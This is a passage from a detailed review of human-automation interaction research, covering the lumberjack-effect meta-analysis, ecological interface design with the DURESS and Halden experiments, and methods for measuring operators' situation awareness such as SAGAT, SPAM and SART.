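| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 | Below 0.001 |
| Performance after it fails and people take over | 9 | −0.34 | 0.03 |
| Workload reported by operators | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The benefit during routine work is well supported, but the other results are less certain. Of the 11 experiments on awareness, five found a loss, four found no effect and two found a gain. Endsley and Kaber's 1999 experiment was one of the two that found a gain. The workload result is weaker than it appears in the table, because the published t-value of −1.28 for 12 experiments corresponds to a one-tailed p-value of about 0.11.

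The method also discards a lot of information. Because many studies did not report effect sizes, the researchers used ranks and treated differences that weren't statistically significant as ties. A small experiment could therefore score zero even if automation had a large effect. Ranking conditions by overall degree of automation can also hide the effect of automating a particular function. Endsley and Kaber found that automating the implementation of decisions impaired recovery, but their experiment scored only 0.03 on recovery because recovery did not change steadily with the overall degree of automation.

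Onnasch and her colleagues found a stronger effect when automation went beyond analysing information and began to select actions. Six experiments crossed this boundary, and the average tau for recovery was −0.90. They infer that operators should stay partly involved in choosing and carrying out actions if recovery is a serious concern. Judging by the individual scores, however, only two of the six experiments measured recovery, and Dietrich Manzey, a co-author of the meta-analysis, worked on both. Designers may be right to be careful about crossing this boundary, but −0.90 is not a reliable estimate of how much it matters.

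### The dispute over nuclear control rooms

Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), argue that the results therefore say little about experts doing complex work. They listed the other four experiments and added one of their own from a nuclear power plant simulator:

| Participants | Tau for routine performance | Tau for recovery | Tau for SA |
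|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel routing drones, outside their own expertise | −0.82 | Not given | 0 |
| Active-duty military personnel supervising several drones | 0 | Not given | 0 |
| Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Airline pilots | +1 | Not given | Not given |
| Licensed nuclear operators | 0 | Not given | +1 |

None of these experiments found a significant loss of awareness. But the first had only six participants and the second had three at each level of automation, so the lack of significant results is very weak evidence that automation had no effect. The table shows that there was too little research on experts to settle whether automation reduces their awareness.

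Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, reported the nuclear experiment in full. Eight licensed crews used a computerised system for working through plant procedures, either manually or with one of three degrees of automation. During each scenario, a pressure relief valve failed to close. With more automation, the crews' measured awareness rose. They did not become worse at dealing with the failure, and their workload did not fall as the lumberjack effect would predict. Jamieson and Skraaning advised designers not to assume that results from simple tasks apply to complex ones.

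Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues made five objections in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. The most important is that the valve failed but the procedure system did not. An aid that keeps working might well help a crew deal with a broken valve, but the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when people lose the aid or it misleads them. Jamieson and Skraaning's 2018 table gives this objection some support, because it lists what appears to be the same experiment under routine performance rather than recovery.

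This distinction can be hard to apply to real accidents. On Air France 447, the autopilot disconnected as designed after the probes iced over, so the automation arguably never failed either, but the pilots still had to take over its work. The nuclear crews kept their procedure system throughout, so their experiment did not test this kind of takeover.

Wickens and colleagues also object to the measure of awareness. After each scenario, the crews rated how important various plant readings had been. An operator could know that a valve's position was important without knowing whether the valve was open. An operator could also recognize its importance only late in the scenario and still score well. SAGAT would have tested what operators knew during the event, but it requires freezing the simulation, which is disruptive in a full-scale simulation with a professional crew.

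Wickens and colleagues raise three other objections. The experiment had no separate measure of routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and failures. The operators reported more out-of-the-loop problems at higher degrees of automation, and Wickens and colleagues think this result deserved more weight. Eight crews may also have been too few. With that number, a comparison of two conditions has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is somewhat larger than one standard deviation of the crews' difference scores. The crews may also have begun to expect trouble, since all four scenarios involved a valve that stayed open.

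Jamieson and Skraaning replied in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) that their sceptical conclusion still stood. They are right that the evidence from experts is thin, and a designer cannot use the meta-analysis to predict how much awareness a nuclear crew would lose. But their experiment doesn't show that experts can take over safely from an aid that fails, and accident records suggest that experts have difficulty. Valerie Gawron's 2019 list of 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents includes about 15 that involved poor awareness or being out of the loop. The list shows that the problem exists outside the laboratory, but it can't be used to estimate how common the problem is, because it leaves out flights on which automation worked or the crew recovered.

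Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that levels of automation are useful to designers at all. They cite, in a 2018 article, several airlines that defined levels for their pilots and then abandoned them, because pilots can combine the autopilot, autothrust and other functions in ways that don't form a single scale. At a 2014 workshop on automated drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the idea useful, and nobody did. Naming the tasks the software performs may therefore help a design team more than giving the whole system a number.

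### The automation conundrum

In a 2017 paper, Endsley described an "automation conundrum" in which more reliable automation leaves people less able to take over when it fails. Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues (2025) explain this in *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* using her model of human oversight. As automation becomes more reliable and handles more conditions, operators pay less attention to information about it, so their awareness falls and they are more likely to miss the moment when they need to intervene.

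The conundrum does not mean that reliable automation is always more dangerous. The number of failures that nobody handles depends on two quantities:

unhandled failures = number of failures × share that the operator does not handle

Suppose an old controller fails 10 times in 1,000 hours and the operator misses or mishandles 10% of the failures. A new controller fails only twice:

| Controller | Failures in 1,000 hours | Share not handled | Unhandled failures |
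|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 10 | 10% | 1.0 |
| New, operator as alert as before | 2 | 10% | 0.2 |
| New, operator less aware | 2 | 40% | 0.8 |
| New, operator much less aware | 2 | 60% | 1.2 |

The new controller has 80% fewer failures, but it is only 20% safer in the third case and is less safe than the old one in the fourth. This effect is limited because the operator can at most mishandle every failure. If the controller failed less than once in 1,000 hours, it would be safer than the old one even if nobody intervened successfully. The conundrum is therefore most serious when automation is reliable enough that people stop watching it but still fails often enough to need their intervention.

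A designer can avoid the need to keep operators aware if the system can fail safely without their help. An automated train that loses its sensors can usually brake to a stop, but an aircraft over the ocean cannot, so its crew have to take over. Extreme reliability might also remove the need, but it is hard to prove in advance because the dangerous cases may be ones that nobody has tested.

Otherwise, design can only soften the conundrum by keeping the operator better informed or giving her more time. Saghafian and colleagues cite evidence that drivers often need about 27 seconds to recover from a secondary task before they take control. A car travelling at 100 km/h covers 750 metres in that time. A warning ten seconds before the automation reaches its limit would be too late for many drivers, however clear it was.

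### Principles for automated systems

One of Endsley and Jones's principles for reducing out-of-the-loop problems is to automate only where needed. Operators must monitor and understand every automated function, so a small saving in effort may not justify adding one. If an operator opens a valve twice a year and has plenty of time to do it, automating the valve saves little effort and adds a way for it to open unexpectedly.

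Designers should automate routine actions before judgment, because the 1995 experiment suggests that people build comprehension by making judgments. Software can log readings or run a standard pump start-up while the operator thinks about what the network needs. In the 1999 experiment, however, automating physical execution made recovery harder, so operators need regular practice at any routine action they may have to take over. Pilots, for example, can fly part of a trip by hand.

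Another principle is to support awareness instead of issuing decisions. A display that shows how long each reservoir will last lets the operator choose and shows her why the choice matters. If the software displays only "use reservoir B", she has to either accept the advice, which is dangerous if it is wrong, or start the analysis again, which is slow. The display of remaining supply still depends on a correct calculation, but an operator who can see it is more likely to notice an absurd result.

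The operator should also stay in control, with the ability to set the goal, change it and stop the automation. Having a real part in the work gives her a reason to keep track of it. A consent button may not be enough to keep her involved. If the software is right 99 times in 100 and asks for approval each time, she can easily get used to approving without checking.

Designers should limit the number of modes and make the current mode visible, to prevent mode errors like the one on Flight 401. Another example in Endsley's slides is the crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg in 1992. The crew may have commanded a descent of 3,300 feet a minute when they wanted an angle of 3.3 degrees, which at an approach speed of 140 knots is only about 800 feet a minute. Displaying the resulting flight path beside the planned one would have made the difference easier to see than a mode label alone.

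Designers should avoid long queues of automated steps. An operator who programs 20 valve movements in advance has little to do while they run, and the situation may have changed by the time the twelfth one runs. Shorter queues with pauses at important points prompt her to reconsider the remaining steps while she can still change them. At each pause, the display should show what has changed since she set up the queue, or she may approve the next batch without reconsidering it.

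### Adaptive automation

Adaptive automation changes the division of work as conditions change, whereas fixed automation does the same work whether the operator is bored or overwhelmed. One type of adaptive automation estimates workload from signals such as heart rate, pupil size and task performance. It takes over a task when the operator seems overloaded and can return it when she has too little to do, which in principle keeps her involved.

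*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) tested two features of adaptive automation with 24 US Army aviators. The aviators did four sessions of simultaneous tasks on a computer. In some sessions the software switched the automation on automatically, while in others the aviators chose whether to hand over a task. The display either showed the automation's state and reasons or left them out.

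Voluntary handovers preserved comprehension much better than forced ones (η² = 0.58). They also helped the aviators judge when to rely on the automation. This supports the principle of keeping people in control. But the more informative display increased workload, and comprehension and projection were better without it. Vogl and colleagues therefore recommend a simple display by default, with explanations on request or at particular stages of a task.

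The participants were already handling several tasks at once, so extra information burdened them heavily. A display with fewer or better-chosen details might have done better, so the result isn't a general reason to hide what automation is doing. Voluntary handovers also have a weakness, since the pilot has to notice the offer and decide whether to accept it. Pilots with attentional tunneling most need the help but may do neither.

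## Ecological interface design as a rival approach

Ecological interface design (EID) starts with the system being controlled before considering the operator. Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen introduced it around 1990, mainly for power stations and other process plants. While a GDTA analyst asks experts what they need to know, an EID analyst works out what the plant is for, which physical laws govern it and what its components can do. The designer then displays these relationships so the operator can see when one no longer holds.

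### Faults that nobody foresaw

*Ecological Interface Design* (Vicente and Rasmussen, 1992) divides the events an operator faces into three groups. Some are routine. Others are rare, but the designers expected them and provided a procedure or an automatic response. The most dangerous are unfamiliar to the operator, and the designers did not foresee them. Rasmussen's laboratory at Risø in Denmark had reviewed 29 serious nuclear cases and 100 air accidents, and concluded that the errors behind them arose in events of this third kind.

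Control room designers commonly chose a set of possible events and worked out what information an operator would need to diagnose each one. Vicente and Rasmussen point out that this method cannot, by definition, cover events nobody thought of.

Ecological interface design instead displays constraints, which are relationships that hold as long as the system works properly. In an intact water tank, for example, the volume changes by the difference between inflow and outflow. Any fault breaks at least one constraint. A display that shows all the constraints relevant to the system's goals should therefore make a fault visible even if nobody predicted it, although the operator may still overlook or misinterpret it.

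### The abstraction hierarchy

Analysts find these constraints through work domain analysis and record them in an abstraction hierarchy, which describes the same system at several levels, from its purpose down to its physical form. Each level explains why the items in the level below are there and how those in the level above are achieved.

In *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II*, Vicente and Rasmussen (1990) apply the method to DURESS, a simulated plant for research. DURESS has two feedwater streams, each with a pump and three valves, and either stream can supply either of two heated reservoirs. The operator must keep one reservoir at 40 °C and the other at 20 °C, with enough water in each to meet a changing demand.

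| Level | What it describes | DURESS |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What the system is for | Meeting the demand for water at 40 °C and at 20 °C |
| Abstract function | Balances of mass and energy | Water and heat entering, stored in and leaving each reservoir |
| Generalised function | Processes that produce those balances | Heating, cooling, and adding, storing and removing water |
| Physical function | Components, their settings and connections | Six valves, two pumps, two heaters |
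| Physical form | Appearance and location | Layout of the pipes and reservoirs |

An operator can use the hierarchy to narrow down a problem. If the temperature in a reservoir drifts, she first checks whether the amount of water or the amount of heat has changed. If the heat has changed, she checks whether the change is in the heat entering or leaving, and then whether the heater or the feedwater is responsible. She does not have to look at components unrelated to the problem.

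The hierarchy also shows where one action will have two effects. Feedwater, for example, both fills a reservoir and cools it. If a reservoir holds 1,000 litres at 40 °C and the operator adds 250 litres at 10 °C, the new temperature is (1,000 × 40 + 250 × 10) / 1,250, or 34 °C. The operator should therefore settle the volume before the temperature. In an earlier study of a similar system, most people took about 12 trials to discover this.

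### Skills, rules and knowledge

The hierarchy determines what to display, and EID uses Rasmussen's distinction between three ways of controlling a system to decide how to display it. In skill-based behaviour, people respond with practised movements, like a driver keeping a car in its lane. In rule-based behaviour, they recognise a cue and take the action that goes with it. In knowledge-based behaviour, they reason from their understanding of how the system works, which is slow and prone to error but is the only option when no rule fits.

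Vicente and Rasmussen want a display that supports all three and never demands more reasoning than the task requires. They have one principle for each:

- For skills, the operator should act directly on the display, for instance by dragging a valve's pointer to a new setting.
- For rules, each cue should correspond to one real constraint in the system.
- For knowledge, the display should show the whole abstraction hierarchy, so that the operator doesn't have to keep it in her head.

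The accident at Three Mile Island shows why the second principle matters. Operators judged how much water was in the reactor's cooling system from the level in one vessel, the pressurizer. This rule worked in normal conditions but failed once steam had formed elsewhere in the system, and the operators didn't know it had this limit. Vicente and Rasmussen argue that the display should have shown them directly that the water had reached boiling conditions.

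Vicente and Rasmussen prefer graphics to numbers because perception is quick and seldom badly wrong. In an experiment by the psychologist Egon Brunswik, people who judged sizes by eye were rarely exactly right but always close. People who calculated were exactly right more often, but their answers varied more than ten times as much. Vicente and Rasmussen claim only that experienced operators who use the same display every day are well placed to rely on perception, not that perception is always better.

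### How the display draws the balances

Two equations describe most of what happens in a DURESS reservoir. The first is the mass balance:

dV/dt = (W_in − W_out) / ρ

The left side is the rate at which the volume V changes, W_in and W_out are the masses of water entering and leaving each second, and ρ is the density of water. The display draws this as a kind of funnel. The width of the top shows the inflow, the width of the bottom shows the outflow, and the height shows the volume. If the bottom is wider than the top, the side slopes and the operator can see that the volume should be falling. If the flows are equal, the side is vertical and the volume should hold steady.

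A second funnel shows the energy balance in the same way, with separate bars for the heat that arrives with the feedwater and the heat from the heater. The other equation connects the two funnels:

T = E / (V × ρ × c)

Here T is the temperature, E is the stored energy (measured from water at 0 °C) and c is the heat needed to warm a kilogram of water by one degree. A diagonal line between the funnels becomes steeper as the volume rises. Another line runs left from the energy level to the diagonal, then drops to the temperature scale. With more water and the same energy, this line runs further left to reach the steeper diagonal, so it drops onto a lower temperature. The operator can see, without remembering the equation, that adding water will cool the reservoir.

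### A leak in the reservoir

Vicente and Rasmussen trace how a leak affects each level of the hierarchy, first disturbing the stored water and heat and eventually threatening the plant's goals. In an invented example of what the operator would see, the 40 °C reservoir holds 1,800 litres, with 6 litres a second flowing in and 6 flowing out to meet demand. A crack then opens, and another litre a second escapes.

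At first, both of the operator's goals still look safe. The outlet supplies 6 litres a second, and the temperature stays at 40 °C because the escaping water carries away only its own heat and the heater is still warming the same inflow. An alarm on temperature or supply would not sound until the reservoir was nearly empty, which would take 30 minutes.

On the EID display, the sides of both funnels are vertical because the measured flows balance. But the volume is falling by 60 litres a minute, and the stored energy is falling in proportion. Balanced flows would keep both steady, so the operator knows that water is leaving by a route the meters do not cover. The operator can detect a blocked valve in a similar way, because the display shows the valve set to open but the flow beside it at zero.

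A broken balance shows that something is wrong but does not always identify the fault. If the outflow meter read a litre a second too low, the operator would see the same pattern as with the leak. Small leaks are hard to tell from ordinary measurement error. If each meter can be wrong by 2%, the balance can be out by 0.24 litres a second in a sound plant. A leak of 0.2 litres a second would fall within that margin, although it would empty the reservoir in two and a half hours. Vicente and Rasmussen (1992) acknowledge that noisy sensors are a limitation and that it would take experiments to find out how well operators cope with them.

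### The same plant with a GDTA-based display

A GDTA of DURESS would start with the operator's goals and might include the decision "How can I keep both reservoirs supplied?" The requirements could look like this:

| Level | SA requirements |
|---|---|
| 1 (perception) | Demand, volume and temperature in each reservoir; state of each pump, valve and heater |
| 2 (comprehension) | Difference between supply and demand; margin before each temperature leaves its permitted range; spare capacity in each feedwater stream |
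| 3 (projection) | Time until a reservoir is empty or overflows; temperature after a planned change in flow |

When the crack opened, this display would show "30 minutes until empty", which the operator has to estimate from the funnels. It would also help her respond. If she raised the inflow to 7 litres a second to replace the lost water, the predicted temperature would show that the heater had to provide about 17% more heat. However, she would have to compare the inflow, outflow and volume herself to work out that there was a leak.

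A good GDTA might well include that comparison, because an expert who had dealt with a leaking reservoir would probably mention it. The analyst would then add "actual change in volume compared with the expected change" at Level 2. For a plant this simple, the two methods could easily produce similar lists. They are more likely to differ in a large plant, where no expert has experienced most of the possible faults.

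### Where should requirements come from?

Advocates of EID doubt that experts can supply a complete list of requirements. In a study that Vicente and Rasmussen cite, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people to estimate the probabilities of different faults from a diagram. Both beginners and technical experts tended to ignore the kinds of fault that the diagram left out. Operators could therefore overlook a requirement that the interviews missed, because it would not appear on the screen.

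GDTA's defenders can reply that goals don't depend on particular events. Whether the trouble is a leak or something no one has ever seen, the operator has to keep the reservoir supplied and needs to know how long until it runs dry. GDTA also doesn't tie the display to a single sequence of actions, a fault Vicente and Rasmussen find in conventional task analysis. This is a good defence of the upper part of the chart, but a weaker one of the detailed requirements at the bottom, which still depend on the experts' experience.

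An analysis based on physics has gaps too. It can show that both reservoirs are short of water, but not that one supplies a hospital and the other a swimming pool. It also can't establish whom the operator should inform or how soon. An analyst can include such facts, because purposes are at the top of the abstraction hierarchy, but she would have to learn them from people who do the work. Vicente and Rasmussen accept that EID covers only the basic functions of an interface. They leave out, for instance, how a display should adapt to what the operator is doing, and suggest combining EID with other work on such questions.

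The designer's model of the physics can be incomplete too. Vicente and Rasmussen give the example of someone tying a shoe by remote control, using a display that shows the positions of the lace and the shoe. If the lace snapped, its tension would be the most useful thing to know, but the designer had not thought it relevant. They reply that laws such as the conservation of mass still hold after a fault, which gives the operator a basis for control. That works for water in a reservoir, but it helps less if the fault involves a quantity nobody measures or a process the designers don't fully understand.

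EID is hardest to apply where few physical laws govern the situation. A military commander has to anticipate an enemy who may change his mind, and no balance equation will reveal the change. Vicente and Rasmussen argue that EID can use any constraint the designer can describe, including legal rules and company policies. They mention a library search system built on similar ideas that users liked very much, but in 1992 they regarded the wider use of EID as an open question. Designers have since applied it to military command, among other fields. One such interface, RAPTOR, shows army units with their vehicles, weapons and ammunition, which limit what a unit can do but don't determine what its commander intends.

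EID has the better case for plants where engineers understand the physics well, especially when the worst accidents are likely to be new ones. Interviews with experts seem indispensable for work that depends mainly on other people's intentions and changing priorities.

### Experiments with DURESS

Vicente and Rasmussen's 1992 paper reports a first test of the third principle, which is to display the whole hierarchy. One display showed only the component settings and the variables the operator had to control. The other added the higher levels of the hierarchy, such as the balances. People with and without theoretical expertise watched sequences of 25 to 30 seconds, then recalled the final values and diagnosed the state of the plant. The plant worked normally in some sequences, had a fault in others, and behaved in ways that broke the laws of physics in others. Participants had no training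 in diagnosis and no feedback.

The fuller display led to better diagnoses, mainly among the experts. People who diagnosed accurately also tended to remember the functional variables, such as flows and balances, but memory for the physical settings was not significantly related to diagnosis. Memory was worse when the plant's behaviour was physically impossible, even though the display looked the same. Vicente and Rasmussen take this as evidence that the fuller display's advantage came from its meaning as well as its graphics.

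The experiment does not show how the display would affect people who had used it for months. *Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance* reports a six-month study with a later version, DURESS II. Participants started up, adjusted and shut down the plant and dealt with routine and unusual faults. One group used an EID display and the other a conventional diagram of the pipes and instruments. The EID group detected faults faster, diagnosed them more accurately and corrected them sooner, although individuals differed substantially.

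These results are good evidence that EID improves on a conventional plant diagram, but weaker evidence that it improves on GDTA, because a GDTA-based display would also have calculated some of the relationships that the conventional diagram left to the operator.

### The nuclear control-room evaluation

The most realistic test took place at the Halden research project in Norway, in a full simulator of a 1,200-megawatt boiling water reactor. *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* (Lau, Jamieson and colleagues, 2008) describes the design. The participants were six crews of licensed operators from the plant that the simulator copied. The ecological displays covered only the turbine side, so the published results concern the turbine operator in each crew.

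The experiment compared three types of display. The traditional displays were computer versions of the plant's wall panels. The advanced displays kept the same diagrams, but process experts had added small trend graphs and some graphics that combined several readings. The third type followed EID. Three scenarios involved faults that operators could resolve with the plant's procedures, and three involved faults that no procedure covered. Lau and colleagues scored each scenario in two phases, before and after the first alarm. A process expert awarded points for actions that other experts had agreed on beforehand.

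The ecological displays had a marked advantage in the scenarios without procedures, but only before the first alarm, while operators were monitoring the plant as an unanticipated fault developed. In the other conditions, the type of display made no difference.

This partly supports EID's main claim about unforeseen faults. The displays helped people notice an unfamiliar problem but did not measurably help them solve it once the alarm had sounded, although EID is also meant to support such problem-solving. With only six crews, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The advantage also appeared in just one of four combinations of scenario and phase, and testing four such combinations separately at the usual 5% level would give about a 19% chance of at least one false positive. A chance result is less likely, however, because Lau and colleagues had predicted that the advantage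 would be greatest in the scenarios without procedures.

*Evaluation of Ecological Interface Design for Nuclear Process Control* (Burns, Skraaning and colleagues, 2008) reports the situation awareness results from the same experiment. According to a related paper by Burns, Jamieson and colleagues, operators had better awareness with the ecological displays than with the traditional ones in scenarios beyond the events the plant was designed for, where they could not rely on procedures. There was no such effect when procedures were available. The awareness and performance findings agree, but they aren't independent confirmations because they come from the same crews in the same sessions.

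### Comparing and combining the two approaches

No published experiment appears to have compared an EID display directly with one based on a GDTA. The advanced displays at Halden come closest, since experts chose what to add to them. But adding graphs to an existing diagram is very different from rebuilding the display around the operator's goals.

The choice of questions could bias a comparison of the two approaches. Researchers usually draw SAGAT questions from a GDTA, which would favour the GDTA-based display, while questions about broken balances would favour EID. A fairer comparison could use both sets and also measure how well operators handle faults chosen by someone who had seen neither display.

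Some designers have combined the two kinds of information. In *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs*, Cha, Barnes and Chen (2019) describe a petrochemical interface by Greg Jamieson that grouped physical, functional and task information. Operators who used it performed better overall and diagnosed faults better than those who used the existing display. Cha and colleagues also include EID among the techniques for showing operators what a software agent is doing, within a model based on the three levels of SA.

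There is less agreement about which approach should provide the framework. *An Ecological Approach to Interface Design* (Flach, Vicente and colleagues, 1998) gives user-centred design a supporting role within the ecological approach. A supporter of SA-oriented design could instead treat the abstraction hierarchy as one more source of SA requirements. Designers already adapt EID considerably. The review *Ecological interface design two decades on* found that applications of EID since 1992 varied in how they used its basic components.

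For a plant like DURESS, combining the two approaches would take little extra work. The analyst could check every balance in the hierarchy against the GDTA chart and ask experts about any missing from the chart. The designer could then keep the funnels and display beside them the time until the reservoir runs dry.

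## Do interfaces designed this way improve awareness and performance?

A new display can improve operators' awareness without improving their performance, so researchers need to measure both. They can record errors and response times fairly easily in a simulator. Awareness is harder to measure because it is in the operator's mind, and the result depends a good deal on the method they choose.

### Freezing the simulation

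Endsley introduced SAGAT in 1988. Suppose the water company wants to use it to compare a new control-room display with the old one. The test would have six steps:

1. Researchers turn SA requirements from the GDTA chart into questions at all three levels. They might ask for the pressure in the northern district (Level 1), which districts are getting less water than they need (Level 2) and which reservoir will run dry first (Level 3).
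2. An operator runs a simulated water network with one of the displays.
3. At a moment she can't predict, the experimenter freezes the simulation and blanks the screens.
4. She answers some of the questions from memory, and the simulation then continues from the same point. The experimenter repeats this several times.
5. The researchers mark her answers against the simulator's record or, for matters of judgment, against the answers of an expert who had all the information. For figures, they can accept anything within a set margin.
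6. They compare the two displays question by question.

The freezes have to come at random times and the questions have to cover many topics. Otherwise, operators would learn what to memorise and when.

The last step matters because a combined score can hide a display's opposite effects on different levels of awareness. Suppose 90% of operators with the old display know the pressure, 60% know which districts are short of water and 30% know which reservoir will run dry first. With the new display, the figures are 70%, 60% and 50%. The average is 60% for both displays, although the new one has improved projection and harmed perception.

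SAGAT takes a lot of preparation because each job needs its own GDTA and set of questions. It is also hard to use outside a simulator. Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023), in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, point out that interruptions spoil the realism of a military field trial and suggest adding short simulated missions in which to use SAGAT. In *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025), including Endsley, examined whether recordings of brain activity could measure awareness without pausing the task.

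### Live questions and self-ratings

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), which Francis Durso and colleagues introduced in 1995, leaves the simulation running and the screens on. The operator receives a signal that a question is waiting and accepts the question when she has time. Researchers measure how long she takes to answer correctly. A quick answer suggests that she already knew the information or knew where to look.

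The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) asks operators to rate themselves, usually after the task. They rate their understanding of the situation (U), the demands on their attention (D) and the attention they had available (S, for supply). The overall score is:

SART score = U − (D − S)

On SART's scales from 1 to 7, an operator might rate her understanding at 5, the demand on her attention at 6 and her supply of attention at 4, for a score of 5 − (6 − 4) = 3. If she rates the demand at 2 in an easier scenario and everything else the same, her score rises to 7, even though her understanding hasn't changed. Green and colleagues report that critics object to SART for this reason, saying that it largely measures workload.

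Another, more basic weakness of self-rating is that an operator who has missed a burst pipe doesn't know she has missed it, so she won't lower her rating. In a 2020 meta-analysis, Endsley found that most studies showed no significant correlation between SART scores and answers to objective questions. SART is cheap and doesn't interrupt operators, but it is better for measuring how confident they feel than how much they know.

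### Does SAGAT test awareness or memory?

The main objection to SAGAT is that blanking the screens turns it into a memory test. A controller who can't recall an aircraft's altitude may still know where to find it, and the display is always there at work. SPAM avoids this problem.

The objection is especially relevant to SA-oriented displays because they are partly meant to reduce how much the operator has to remember. If a display always shows the time left before a reservoir runs dry, she has less reason to remember it. She could do worse on a SAGAT question about it than someone who had to work it out, even though her display is more useful.

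In 2021, Endsley published a meta-analysis of 243 studies that compared SAGAT, SPAM and their variants. She had devised SAGAT, so she was not a neutral judge. Her main results were:

| | SAGAT | SPAM |
|---|---|---|
| Studies in which the measure detected an expected difference in awareness | 94% | 64% |
| Studies in which using the measure harmed performance or affected workload | 0 of 11 | 6 of 15 |
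| Average correlation with performance, counting only results at or near statistical significance | 0.46 | 0.41 |

She also found no support for a link between SAGAT scores and working memory. This is a good answer to the claim that SAGAT merely rewards a good memory, but it doesn't fully answer the point about displays, because an operator with an excellent memory may still rely on the screen for a figure instead of memorizing it. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking about things an operator must keep in mind to act in time, such as which district is in trouble, rather than exact readings.

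The 94% in the first row of the table makes SAGAT look somewhat better than it should, because it comes only from the 64 studies that used the technique as Endsley intended, with proper freezes, separate scores and enough participants. For all 152 SAGAT studies, the figure was 85.5%. The calculation also assumes that every expected difference is real. If a new display has no effect on awareness, a good measure should find no difference, but that result would count against the measure.

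SPAM also has problems. Operators can postpone a question until they are less busy, so researchers learn least about awareness during busy periods, when it is most at risk. In some studies, SPAM scores also correlate with workload.

*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), which combines 14 systematic reviews, recommends SAGAT as current best practice. Much of its evidence comes from Endsley's own two meta-analyses, so it isn't independent confirmation. It also found little good evidence on whether SAGAT gives consistent results. In one study of nursing students, Cronbach's alpha, which measures how well a test's items agree with one another, ranged from 0.37 to 0.72. Researchers usually want at least 0.70. Low agreement may matter less for SAGAT than for a personality test, since someone can know the pressure in one district but not the level in a distant reservoir.

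### Trials of the displays

*A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Situation Awareness* (Fang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) counted 2,860 studies published up to 2024, 572 of them in healthcare. Very few studies seem to have compared a display designed with Endsley's whole method to another display. The best evidence comes from hospital displays that follow similar principles.

Koch, Weir and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of the effect of information integration in displays for ICU nurses*, tested a display of this kind that integrated information about medication, the patient's condition and team communication. Twelve experienced nurses from a burn and trauma intensive-care unit in Salt Lake City answered questions using paper versions of this display and of the traditional ones, and the researchers varied which came first. Nurses answered 85.3% of questions correctly with the integrated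 display and 61.8% with the traditional displays. Their median times were 26.0 and 42.1 seconds, respectively. The integrated display helped most with perception and comprehension.

Wrong answers fell from 38.2% to 14.7%, which is a large effect. Because every nurse used both displays, 12 participants were enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 2.34 to 5.57, where 1 would mean no difference. But all the nurses came from one unit, and they were looking for the answer to a question they had just read. This kind of test is closer to SPAM than to SAGAT, and it doesn't show whether the nurses would notice an unexpected change while busy with something else. That matters on a real ward, because intensive-care staff look at the patient monitor for only 3% of their working time, or just under 15 minutes in an eight-hour day, according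 to a finding cited in *The Visual Patient Avatar ICU Facilitates Information Transfer of Written Information*.

*Novel Interface Designs for Patient Monitoring Applications in Critical Care Medicine* describes another experiment, which tested a decision instead of knowledge. Sixteen intensive-care nurses looked after two simulated patients at once and decided which needed attention first. They used two integrated displays, one of which arranged the last 12 hours of data around a clock face, and a commercial monitor with four infusion pumps. With the integrated displays, they decided faster and more accurately and reported less frustration, yet nine of the 16 preferred the conventional equipment. The researchers didn't ask why. Familiarity is one possible reason, but the nurses may also have seen a drawback that the task didn't reveal.

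The nurses' preference is a reason for caution about the study closest to Endsley's method. In *From Theory to Practice*, Onal, Craddock and colleagues describe an interface for operators of electric mining shovels. Three of the four authors, including Endsley, worked for SA Technologies, and the fourth worked for a mining company. They interviewed or observed ten operators, produced a GDTA and had four operators check it. They then designed screens that warned of nearby objects, showed when the bucket had lost a tooth and helped keep valuable ore out of the waste dump.

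Four operators and two supervisors reviewed the designs. On a seven-point scale, the operators rated them 6 or higher for being easy to read, easy to remember, helpful and likely to reduce hazards. Onal and colleagues didn't compare the designs with another display or measure awareness or performance, and the operators hadn't used the screens to move ore, even in a simulator. They call their results preliminary and recommend tests with simulated or real tasks. Their study shows that a team can carry out the first two parts of the method and produce screens that operators like, but it provides hardly any evidence about safety.

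More recent work on patient monitors also draws on Endsley's theory. *Avatar-based patient monitoring improves information transfer, diagnostic confidence and reduces perceived workload* reports a computer-based comparison at several hospitals, in which staff used either a conventional monitor or an animated picture of a patient that represented the readings. The results, given in the title, support the idea that people take in some information better when they don't have to interpret every number, but a GDTA would not necessarily lead designers to an animated patient.

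An early military comparison is even harder to interpret. In a 1988 study described by Green and colleagues, Endsley used an objective test of awareness to compare old and new avionics. Upgrades to the new targeting system helped operators find enemy aircraft. Because the equipment itself had improved, the result is better evidence that the test could detect a difference than that a display design method works.

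Other results are mixed. In the experiment by Vogl and colleagues, Army aviators understood the situation less well when the display explained more about the automation, and the ecological displays at Halden helped in only one of four conditions. Adding information to support awareness can therefore fail to improve it or make it worse.

### What the trials leave open

Most of these trials compared a whole new design with existing equipment. Koch and colleagues' display may have worked because the designers understood nurses' decisions, or mainly because the nurses had fewer places to look. Any competent designer might have put the information in one place without analysing goals or thinking about levels of awareness.

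Testing a third display could separate these explanations. It would show all the traditional readings neatly on one screen, without organising them around goals or calculating anything from them. If nurses did as well with it as with the integrated display, the benefit would come from having the readings in one place. If they did much worse, the case for SA-oriented design would be stronger.

The measured gain also depends partly on how bad the old display was. If it was bad enough, almost any careful redesign will beat it. Researchers can avoid this problem by first having an experienced team improve the old display with ordinary usability methods, at about the same cost as the redesign.

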